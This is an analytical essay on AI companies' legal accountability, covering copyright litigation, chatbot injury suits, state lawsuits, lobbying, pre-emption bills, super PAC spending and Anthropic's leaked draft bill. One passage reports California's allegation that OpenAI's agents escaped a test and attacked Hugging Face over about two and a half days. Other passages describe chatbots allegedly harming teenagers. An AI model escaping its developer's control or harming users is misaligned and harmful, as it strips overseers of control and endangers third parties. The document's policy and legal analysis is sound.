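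Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies copyright to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. A headnote has to state a point of law accurately, so its writer has limited freedom. The court's view was, in effect, that editors still choose which point to make and which facts to include.

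### Bartz v. Anthropic

Andrea Bartz, a thriller writer, and two other authors sued Anthropic in 2024. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million book files from pirate sites, and later bought and scanned millions of printed books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training an AI model on books was fair use, and so was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) summarises the result as permission to train on legally purchased books.

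Alsup then let the authors sue on behalf of a class, meaning everyone with the same kind of claim. American copyright law allows a court to award damages for each work without proof of loss. The parties eventually listed 482,460 works. At the usual minimum of $750 per work, damages would come to about $362 million, and at the maximum of $150,000 for wilful copying, about $72 billion. Together, the authors could threaten the company's survival, though any one of them would have struggled to pay for a case like this.

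The two sides agreed on $1.5 billion in August 2025. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), which Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín issued on 20 July 2026, sets out the terms:

- Anthropic pays about $3,000 a work before costs and lawyers' fees, which the author and publisher share.
- It destroys the pirated files.
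- Class members give up claims over past copying of the listed books.
- They keep any claims over what Claude writes, and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards.

Class members had claimed 91.3% of the listed works by April 2026, an exceptionally high rate. The owners of only 1,802 works had validly opted out. Some authors complained that $3,000 was too little, given the $150,000 maximum. The judge replied that they might have lost at trial and received nothing, and that an appeals court might have found an enormous award unconstitutional. Others wanted her to order Anthropic to delete its models, but she said that went beyond the settlement.

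In the settlement, Anthropic states that none of its commercially released language models had either pirate collection in its training data, although news reports such as the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) describe the books as training material for Claude. The company was paying for how it had acquired and kept the books, because Alsup had already ruled that training on them was lawful.

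His ruling on training stands but does not bind other courts, as Silicon Canals notes. The case settled before an appeals court reviewed the ruling, so it did not produce the precedent that The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* says the rest of the industry was dreading. Payment may also be delayed, because several people have appealed against the approval, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

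### Whether Anthropic paid a penalty or a price

The Bartz settlement is large relative to the cost of the books, so it looks like a penalty that would make a company wish it had obeyed the law. But it also looks like a price the company would be content to pay, because it is small relative to the company's value.

At an assumed price of $20 each, the 482,460 listed books would have cost Anthropic less than $10 million. It paid more than 150 times that in the settlement for taking them from pirate sites. Since Alsup had ruled that buying and scanning books was lawful, the settlement gives other developers a strong reason to do that instead.

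According to press reports, HarperCollins offered its authors a deal in 2024 that valued a three-year AI licence at $5,000 a title. Anthropic's settlement paid $3,000 a title. It gave Anthropic no licence, but the sum is not much of a punishment if someone would willingly have paid more for permission.

Anthropic announced a $13 billion funding round in the same week as the settlement. The round valued the company at $183 billion.

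| Compared with | Amount | $1.5 billion as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Money raised in September 2025 | $13 billion | 11.5% |
| Anthropic's value in September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's value in May 2026 | $965 billion | 0.2% |
| Maximum damages for the listed works | $72 billion | 2.1% |

The payment was large enough to matter to Anthropic's accounts, but the company could spread it out. AI Law Wiki's *News Anthropic 1.5B Settlement 2026* lists four instalments, the last due in September 2027. Investors evidently did not think the payment threatened the business, whose value rose more than fivefold in the nine months after the settlement.

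The delay helped Anthropic more than paying in instalments did. The company began downloading pirated books in 2021, the year it raised $124 million in its first large funding round. A $1.5 billion bill then would have been twelve times that sum and would probably have ended the company. Four years later, it could pay the bill from a single round. An early investor who sold shares in between would have borne none of the cost, unless the buyer had demanded a discount for the legal risk.

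Veitch's modest thesis partly holds here. The authors had a legal claim and a defendant who could pay, so Anthropic did not escape accountability for the listed books. But the settlement left out many of the seven million files. Some were duplicates, and others were books that nobody had registered with the US Copyright Office in time, including many foreign ones. Their copyright owners can still sue, but few will find it worthwhile without a class action or fixed damages.

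### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another federal judge in San Francisco, decided a similar case, in which thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta over its use of pirated books to train its Llama models. PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026) explains that Chhabria found the use highly transformative, so the authors needed to win decisively on harm to the market for their books. They had produced no evidence of such harm, and he ruled for Meta.

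Chhabria said that the thirteen authors had made the wrong arguments, and that his ruling for Meta did not make its training lawful in general. He and Alsup disagree about why training might be unfair. Alsup compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write, which may also lead to competing books without infringing anyone's copyright. Chhabria thought the comparison ignored the scale, because one person with a language model can produce countless books that crowd out human writers. If judges accept his view, a later group of authors with good sales data could win a similar case.

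The authors have asked to appeal early, arguing that judges have already reached different conclusions, according to Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*. More authors have sued in the meantime, and PayAuthors' *Judge Chhabria finds the Hobbs, Older and Sheard author suits against Meta* (2026) reports that Chhabria took over three of their cases on 28 October 2026.

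One claim in the original case is still pending. Meta downloaded the books with BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file normally also upload pieces of it to others. The authors say Meta therefore distributed pirated books as well as copying them. Meta replies that the uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use, because the software works that way.

Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, describes how hard it has been to test this. A Meta engineer wrote a script to stop uploading after a download finished, though apparently not during the download. In early 2025 Meta admitted that it had held back relevant documents until after the deadline for exchanging evidence. Chhabria let the authors collect more, and in September 2026 a magistrate judge ordered Meta to hand over the records of every command typed on the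 servers involved. An agency or a journalist could seldom obtain such records, but the authors got them only because they had kept their case going for three years despite losing most of it.

### From non-profit datasets to commercial models

Many training datasets came from volunteers, universities and charities. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has copied billions of web pages since 2007, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 largely on a filtered version of its archive. EleutherAI, then an informal group of volunteer researchers, released a free dataset called the Pile in 2020. It included Books3, a collection of almost 200,000 pirated books. Meta listed Books3 as training material in its 2023 paper on the first Llama models.

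Images followed a longer path:

1. Common Crawl copied web pages that contained pictures and captions.
2. LAION, a German non-profit association, picked out the links and captions, downloaded the pictures to check that they matched, and published a list of more than five billion links.
3. Stability AI, a London company that had helped to fund LAION's work, used parts of the list to train Stable Diffusion, which generates images.

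In 2022 the writer Andy Baio called this pattern "AI data laundering". He argued that companies were benefiting commercially from copying that academics and non-profits could defend as research.

A German photographer, Robert Kneschke, sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures. The Hamburg Regional Court ruled in 2024 that LAION could rely on an exception for scientific research because it had published its dataset free of charge, even though companies could use it too. An appeals court upheld the result in December 2025.

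That ruling protects only LAION. A company that trains on the pictures has to download them itself and needs its own legal defence for doing so. The laundering therefore gives the company no legal protection, but it may still help in practice, because a photographer who sues the non-profit will probably lose, and the company that profited may have done its copying in another country.

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London but dropped its main claim during the trial in 2025 because it had no evidence that anyone had trained Stable Diffusion in Britain. It still argued that the finished model was itself an illegal copy that Stability had brought into the country. Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected this argument on 4 November 2025 because the model did not store any pictures. She found only limited trade mark infringement, where the model had reproduced Getty's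 watermark. Getty obtained permission to appeal.

The result fits Veitch's description, at least in Britain, even if nobody intended it. A British company made a product from other people's photographs, and no British court decided whether it was allowed to. There is no sign that Stability AI chose foreign servers to avoid British copyright law, and large cloud data centres are often in the United States anyway.

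A week later, the Munich Regional Court reached a different conclusion in a case against OpenAI. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, showed that ChatGPT would reproduce the lyrics of well-known songs in reply to simple requests. The court held that the model had memorised the lyrics, that this counted as copying, and that the European exception for analysing text and data did not cover it. It held OpenAI responsible, rejecting the company's argument that users were responsible for what they asked the model to produce. The decision was open to appeal.

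The two judgments conflict less than they seem to, because they concerned different laws and different kinds of model, and Getty had accepted that Stable Diffusion did not contain its pictures. The German judgment contradicts Veitch's remark most clearly, because the court found that a leading AI developer had infringed copyright and ordered it to stop.

In the American cases against Anthropic and Meta, no court has ordered the developer to pay for training. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, and courts are still deciding whether companies may train on books without permission. So the narrowest version of Veitch's remark still holds in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

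### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Copyright owners can at least point to a copy of their work, but people who say a chatbot injured them have to prove what caused the injury, and often which company made the product.

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app on which users talk to invented characters. The chatbot was modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. In October 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. She alleged that the app was defective and that the company had failed to warn families about it.

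Character Technologies answered that the US Constitution's First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred the whole case. AEI's *Free speech or culpable conduct* quotes the company's argument that courts consistently dismiss claims against media and technology companies over harmful speech, including speech said to have led to a suicide. The company also argued that the app's users have a right to receive speech and would lose something if a court ordered changes to the chatbots.

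In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted that the company could rely on its users' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold that a chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a report carried by Middle Tennessee State University. She also allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product where the complaint concerned its design rather than the ideas the characters expressed. A claim about missing age checks, for example, does not depend on what any character said.

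*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, criticises Judge Conway's constitutional analysis as cursory. The objection has some force, because if chatbots' words had no constitutional protection, a state could forbid them to discuss abortion or criticise a governor. Conway did not rule that they have none. Character.AI read her order as leaving the matter open, saying in a statement published by Futurism that the court was not ready to rule on all its arguments.

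### Google's part in the case

Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked on chatbots at Google before starting their company. Google rehired them under the licence-and-hire deal of August 2024. That deal came six months after Setzer's death and could not by itself make Google responsible for it, so Garcia had to rely on Google's earlier role.

She argued that Google was a "component part manufacturer", like a company that supplies the brakes for another company's car. Such a supplier can be liable if it took a substantial part in building its component into the final product. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, lists the allegations that persuaded the judge to let this claim proceed. They include allegations that Google invented and first built the underlying model and helped to integrate its models into the app.

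Google responded that it and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge nevertheless dismissed only one claim, for intentionally inflicting emotional distress.

At this stage a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides whether they would justify a remedy. The court has therefore not found that Google helped to build the app, or that the app caused the death. But the ruling shows that keeping two companies legally separate, as a licence-and-hire deal does, is a weaker defence than it might seem. The judge considered what Google had allegedly contributed to the product, and it did not matter that Google had never owned the company.

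### What the Character.AI settlements leave unknown

Garcia settled with all the defendants in January 2026, before the case reached a jury. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants included both founders and Google, and that they also settled four similar cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case.

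The court documents did not disclose the settlement terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the families received, or whether Google paid most of it on behalf of the much smaller Character.AI. They also cannot see the internal emails and test results that a trial would have made public, so other parents cannot learn from this case whether Character.AI knew of any danger its characters posed to teenagers.

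A class settlement is far more open than a private injury settlement. A judge had to approve the Bartz agreement in public, and anyone can read what Anthropic promised and why authors objected. Private injury settlements seldom get that much scrutiny, though a judge often has to approve one that involves a child.

Families have good reasons to settle. A trial would have meant years of lawyers examining a dead child's private messages, with a real chance of losing. Miller (2026), in *Character AI, Google avoid risks by settling US case over chatbot safety*, contrasts Character.AI and Google with social media firms, which were about to fight similar claims in court. By settling, they also avoided an appeals court ruling on whether chatbots' output is speech, so the next family to sue will have to argue the point again.

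A settlement can cost a company more than a verdict would have, so it would be wrong to call this evasion without knowing the amount. But accountability also means explaining one's conduct to someone who can judge it, and nobody at either company had to do that in a public courtroom.

### Suits against OpenAI, and what its contract can do

The best-known death case against OpenAI concerns Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI had rushed the model to market. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits in California, four over deaths and three for people who said that ChatGPT had damaged their mental health. The allegations in all these suits were untested when filed.

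OpenAI's written answer in the Raine case shows how a contract can support a defence. The company said that its terms barred people under eighteen from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and barred all users from bypassing its safety measures. It also said that ChatGPT had urged the boy to seek help more than a hundred times, and that he had been at risk long before he used it.

The argument based on the terms is the weakest of these. A contract binds the people who agree to it, but minors can usually cancel theirs, and parents who sue over their own loss may never have agreed to one. In claims about defective products, misuse tends to help a manufacturer only if the manufacturer could not have foreseen it, and it is easy to foresee that a teenager would use a free chatbot without asking a parent.

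OpenAI has a stronger defence on causation. Suicide usually has several causes, and courts long treated it as a person's own act, for which nobody else was liable. They now make exceptions, but claimants still have to show that the product was a substantial factor. The evidence on this point is unusually good in chatbot cases because the company holds transcripts of all the user's conversations with the chatbot. The parents can cite the replies that made things worse, and OpenAI can cite the ones that gave a helpline number.

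Terms of service can also keep a case out of court. Many consumer contracts, including OpenAI's in the United States, send disputes to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides them in private. The contracts usually forbid class actions too, so customers cannot sue as a group, as authors did successfully in Bartz. Those authors could do so because they had not agreed to Anthropic's terms.

A Texas mother told a Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that Character.AI had tried to force her family into arbitration under terms her son had accepted at fifteen. She said the same terms limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI denied ever offering her $100 or claiming such a limit. If her account is right, this is a clearer example of venture legalism than anything in the copyright cases, because the company used an ordinary contract, lawful on its face, to try to move a claim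 over a serious injury to a child into private arbitration and limit it to $100.

Defenders of arbitration point out that it is quicker and cheaper than a trial. That is a fair argument when the dispute is over a subscription fee, but much less persuasive when it concerns a danger to other customers, who will never hear what the arbitrator learned.

### Suits by states and nonprofits

A state can sue a company without having agreed to its terms of service or suffered an injury itself. Florida sued over AI harm in June 2026, and California sued OpenAI on 16 November.

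Rob Bonta's suit concerns the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test. According to the complaint from the California Department of Justice, hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with its models.

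The most interesting part of the complaint for Veitch's theory is its treatment of autonomy. Veitch thinks that an agent's independence puts its conduct beyond legal categories. Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI as science fiction and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. He asks the court to judge the people who decided how to run the test, which is an ordinary question about care and does not require judging the agents. Because he sued both the charity and the company, neither can simply blame the other.

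If Bonta wins, the penalty could be very small or very large, because California's unfair competition statute allows up to $2,500 per violation and courts have some freedom in how they count violations. If a judge counted each of the 80 or so occasions on which OpenAI allegedly lost control of its agents, the maximum would be about $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If the judge instead counted each person who read a misleading statement about safety, and ten million Californians had read it, the maximum would be $25 billion. Bonta has also asked for an injunction, and a court order to change how OpenAI tests its models might matter more than either penalty.

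Four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits that included Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, Claims Journal reported in November 2026. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing more advanced models, a much more drastic request than California's. They rely on the same unfair competition law and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

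Those warnings make it hard for the companies to claim nobody foresaw the danger. But since 2004, private claimants under this law have had to show that they themselves lost money or property. California's supreme court eased the rule in 2023 by allowing an association of doctors to sue an insurer because the association's staff had spent time responding to the insurer's policy. The nonprofits could make the same argument about their work on AI.

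The harder obstacle is that the harm they fear has not happened. Courts sometimes forbid a dangerous activity before anyone gets hurt, as when a neighbour plans to store explosives beside a school, but there the danger is well understood and the order affects one site. Here a judge would have to predict the effects of models that do not exist yet and supervise research at five of the richest companies in the world. Many judges would say that such a large decision belongs to the legislature.

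## Lobbying records and scored promises: how firms shape the rules

Legislatures can change the rules that courts apply, and AI companies have lobbied them hard in Brussels, Sacramento and Washington. Some of this lobbying resembles regulatory entrepreneurship, but most of it concerns laws that had not been passed. A company can ask for a rule, try to weaken one, or try to influence who will enforce it. Enforcement clauses usually get the least attention, although a strict duty achieves little if the only official responsible for enforcing it lacks the power or staff to do so.

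American companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023 and $1.76 million for 2024, while Anthropic's figure rose from $280,000 to $720,000. The filings list bills and subjects but not what the lobbyists asked for. Letters and leaked drafts are better evidence of that, though outsiders see only a few of them.

### Mistral and the EU AI Act

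The European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and sorted AI systems by their use. A program that ranks job applicants, for example, would face strict duties. In 2022 OpenAI argued in a paper to officials that its general-purpose models were not high-risk in themselves, as TIME revealed in June 2023. By then Sam Altman was touring the world asking governments to regulate AI. He may have sincerely wanted rules for more powerful future systems, but OpenAI had asked for lighter treatment of what it was already selling.

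The European Parliament voted that same month to put duties on the models themselves. The best-known opponent was Mistral, a Paris start-up founded that spring by three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers. Cédric O, a Mistral adviser and shareholder, had been France's digital minister until 2022. He helped organise an open letter in which more than 150 executives warned that the Parliament's text would make Europe less competitive. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of these models regulate themselves through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first.

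The Parliament's negotiators refused, and the compromise of December 2023 included binding duties. Developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also test them for serious risks, report incidents and protect them from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Models that anyone can download and modify, such as those Mistral was known for, are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they are in the most powerful group. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

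Mistral and its allies therefore lost on self-regulation but won concessions. Mistral's influence on this outcome is unclear, since Germany had an AI start-up of its own to protect and all three governments worried about falling behind the United States. Mistral also had a reasonable case, because compliance costs burden a company with a few dozen employees far more than they burden Google. The calculation threshold partly addresses that concern.

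The claim that Europe needed an independent champion looked weaker in February 2024, when Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt misled. But the deal does not prove that Mistral had argued in bad faith, since a start-up may have few other ways to get the customers and computing power it needs.

### California's SB 1047 and SB 53

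In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and required their developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass deaths or $500 million in damage from an attack on infrastructure. Meta, Google, OpenAI and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than individual states, should regulate AI, although no comparable bill was close to passing in Congress.

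Some opponents were not defending a large AI company. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li feared that developers would stop sharing their models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with modified versions. Li had founded a start-up with money from Andreessen Horowitz, but many academics without such ties shared her worry.

Anthropic said in July 2024 that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it, including by limiting the attorney general's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm had happened. Wiener accepted many of the changes, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic had asked for both a rule and weaker enforcement of it. It argued that officials did not yet know enough to prescribe good safety practice, so the law should punish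 bad outcomes instead. That reasoning works for harms a company can pay for, but much less well for a catastrophe that would bankrupt the developer, as Shavell's model of the judgment-proof firm predicts.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest models. A year later he signed another Wiener bill, SB 53, which followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed and Li had helped lead.

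| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (signed in 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to take reasonable care against catastrophe | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat | $1 million per violation |

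A developer that spent $1 billion on computing for a model could have paid $100 million under SB 1047 for a first violation that caused serious harm, but pays at most $1 million per violation under SB 53.

SB 53 cleverly turns voluntary promises into legal duties. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and the attorney general can fine them for breaking it. But each company writes its own plan, so a cautious company could face stricter duties than a careless one. A company can also change its plan, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons.

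Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53. OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with a federal agency. Its proposal would have left the duties largely in place but moved much of the supervision from California to the EU or the federal government.

Supporters of the bill also accused OpenAI of intimidation. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, which sponsored SB 53, said a sheriff's deputy had come to his home with a subpoena from OpenAI demanding his private messages about the bill. OpenAI had issued the subpoena in its lawsuit with Elon Musk and said it wanted to know whether Musk was funding its critics. Encode had publicly supported Musk's side in that case, so OpenAI had some reason to ask about funding, but that doesn't clearly explain why it needed Calvin's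 messages about the bill.

California has since restored a small part of what SB 1047 would have required. According to IAPP, a professional association for privacy and AI governance, Newsom signed a bill in 2026 that will create a register of AI auditors by January 2029. Neither of the two AI bills IAPP discusses has a shutdown requirement.

### Bills that would limit liability

A legislature can also protect developers from lawsuits. In 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican from Wyoming, proposed the RISE Act. It would give a developer immunity when a professional, such as a doctor, harms a client by relying on the developer's AI. The developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails, and would remain liable for reckless conduct. Lummis argues that a doctor can check an AI's advice in a way that an ordinary customer cannot. But a doctor can follow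 the published guidance carefully and still miss an error, which could leave the patient with nobody to sue.

The original version of another California bill, SB 813, offered developers a defence against injury claims if they obtained a certificate from an approved private body. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, supported the bill. Such a scheme can improve safety if the certifiers are strict, because companies would spend money on precautions to earn the protection. But if certifiers compete for customers, the most lenient one may win the most business.

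The broadest proposal was Illinois's SB 3444, which OpenAI was backing, according to an April 2026 WIRED report. It would shield frontier developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion in property damage, provided the developer had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly and had published its safety reports. If a company skipped a sensible test and its model then helped someone poison 200 people, the victims could argue under ordinary negligence law that the company should have run the test. SB 3444 would instead require them to prove recklessness, which means roughly that the company knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

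OpenAI said it wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules and to reduce serious risks while keeping AI available. The bill is still among the clearest evidence for Veitch's modest thesis, because it would have removed liability by statute for foreseeable harms, and only for the largest of them. Anthropic opposed it. That spring, Illinois passed a different bill, the frontier safety law SB 315. That law and California's AB 316, which stops developers from blaming the AI for what it did, suggest that legislatures are at least as willing to extend developers' responsibilities as to cut them.

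### The campaign for pre-emption

A company that gets the rules it wants in California gains less if New York and Illinois then pass stricter laws. Pre-emption, in which a national law displaces state laws on the same subject, would settle the rules for every state at once.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, without putting any federal rules in their place. The Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. President Trump then sought a similar result by executive order. In December, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump's AI Executive Order* (2025), he instructed the attorney general to sue states over AI laws the attorney general considers unconstitutional, and made some federal funding conditional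 on states' AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but states may hesitate to pass one if they could lose funding or be sued.

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered states a better deal. Their draft would override state laws on AI models for three years. In return, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, developers would face federal rules on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and the draft would set up independent bodies to verify the developers' work.

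Roll Call (2026) reports that states could still regulate how people use AI, but California would lose its law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another law on watermarks. Trahan's office said that the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Their power to enforce matters because state officials brought the cases against OpenAI and negotiated the conditions on its restructuring.

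In *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), Charlie Bullock of LawAI called the draft's safety rules the best federal framework proposed so far. But he thought the draft would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so many state laws. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft.

The argument for one national law is serious. A model trained in Texas and run in Oregon reaches users in every state, and fifty sets of reporting rules would burden a small developer more than a trillion-dollar one. Congress is also elected, so overriding the states would not evade democracy. The effect on accountability depends on what replaces the state laws. If Congress requires the same disclosure and lets the same officials enforce it, the public loses little. The 2025 moratorium would have removed duties without replacing them.

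### Money in the November 2026 elections

Investors and AI companies also tried to influence who would write the national law, mostly by donating to super PACs. These committees can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, $25 million | Anthropic; Dario Amodei, $1 million |
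| What it wants | Light regulation and one national law that overrides the states | Stronger safeguards |
| Spending on Alex Bores | More than $8.1 million against him | About $15 million for him |

Bores, a New York legislator, co-wrote the state's RAISE Act, a safety law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it after cutting its largest fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bores came second in a June Democratic primary for Congress to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores, whose law it disliked, but the seat did not go to an opponent of regulation.

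Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported in February that Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million. Its actual spending on candidates was far lower. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts spending up to 6 November of $27.9 million by groups on Leading the Future's side of the debate and $44.4 million by groups that wanted stricter rules or ran against the industry. Another tracker, which Stan cites, puts the total for AI groups at $79 million rather than Gage's $72 million, which also suggests a smaller campaign than Leading the Future had announced.

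Leading the Future started with about $100 million and finished with just over $20 million, and the tallies don't account for much of the difference. Some may have gone on staff and issue advertisements, and some of the original sum may have been pledges. Anthropic's contribution is also hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the company gave millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that none of it went on elections. But the nonprofit could use that money for policy work and spend more of its other donations on campaigns.

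In the general election, the industry's groups avoided most close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested seats. Leading the Future's biggest exception was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reached much the same conclusion after the vote.

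A political group's win rate, whether high or low, is poor evidence of its influence. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, explains that groups raise their win rates by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main group, told a newsletter that it had backed winners in about 92% of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of 18 competitive races. Its defeats are also poor evidence that it lacks influence, because the Democrats did so well in 2026 that most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever had paid for their advertisements.

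In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks that AI rarely decided how people voted outside some local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, since someone can care about data centres and still vote for their usual party.

If the money had any effect, it may have been on politicians who never became targets. A state legislator who watched Leading the Future spend $8.1 million against Bores might drop a similar bill for fear of being targeted, and no spending record would show it. But this fear should fade if targets keep winning or, as in New York, lose to opponents who agree with them. Hashim considers strong federal AI legislation much more likely now that the Democrats have won Congress, although it would still need President Trump's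 signature.

An AI company pays for Public First, so a sceptic could object that it is no better than its rival. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to capture the regulators. Large developers can afford compliance costs that would ruin a new competitor, so Anthropic might gain from strict rules. The accusation became less convincing when Anthropic's own draft bill leaked, because critics found the bill too weak.

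### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Anthropic publicly urged Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes how it would work:

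1. A developer hires an independent evaluator, who has registered with the Commerce Department, to check its models.
2. The developer can pay the evaluator as long as the payment does not depend on the result.
3. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk must tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours.
4. The department can ask a federal court to block the model, and has to prove its case there.
5. No other agency or official can suspend the model.

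The court could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's control. Under the bill, the department could not act even if it proved that a model was about to help criminals shut down several hospitals, killing 40 people and doing $600 million in damage.

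*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act. Both would require outside evaluation of developers and override the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. But the FRONTIER Act would license evaluators, while Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Bullock predicts that these self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least troublesome audit. Accountants who audit listed companies are also paid by the companies they audit, but they need a licence, and a public board inspects their work.

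Nathan Calvin, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", points out that it would require judges to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving it on sale. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks blocking one would probably become harder than it is now.

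Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on company security, models that escape and AI that automates AI research. But he objects that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said the draft was a starting point for discussion and left out some things Anthropic wants. It took its thresholds from California law, though he thought they should probably be revisited. He said it kept state laws on whistleblowers and children's safety and still let people sue developers under state liability law. He accepted that the wording on pre-emption was "not precise enough"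 and promised to give states a clearer role, for example in setting standards for evaluators.

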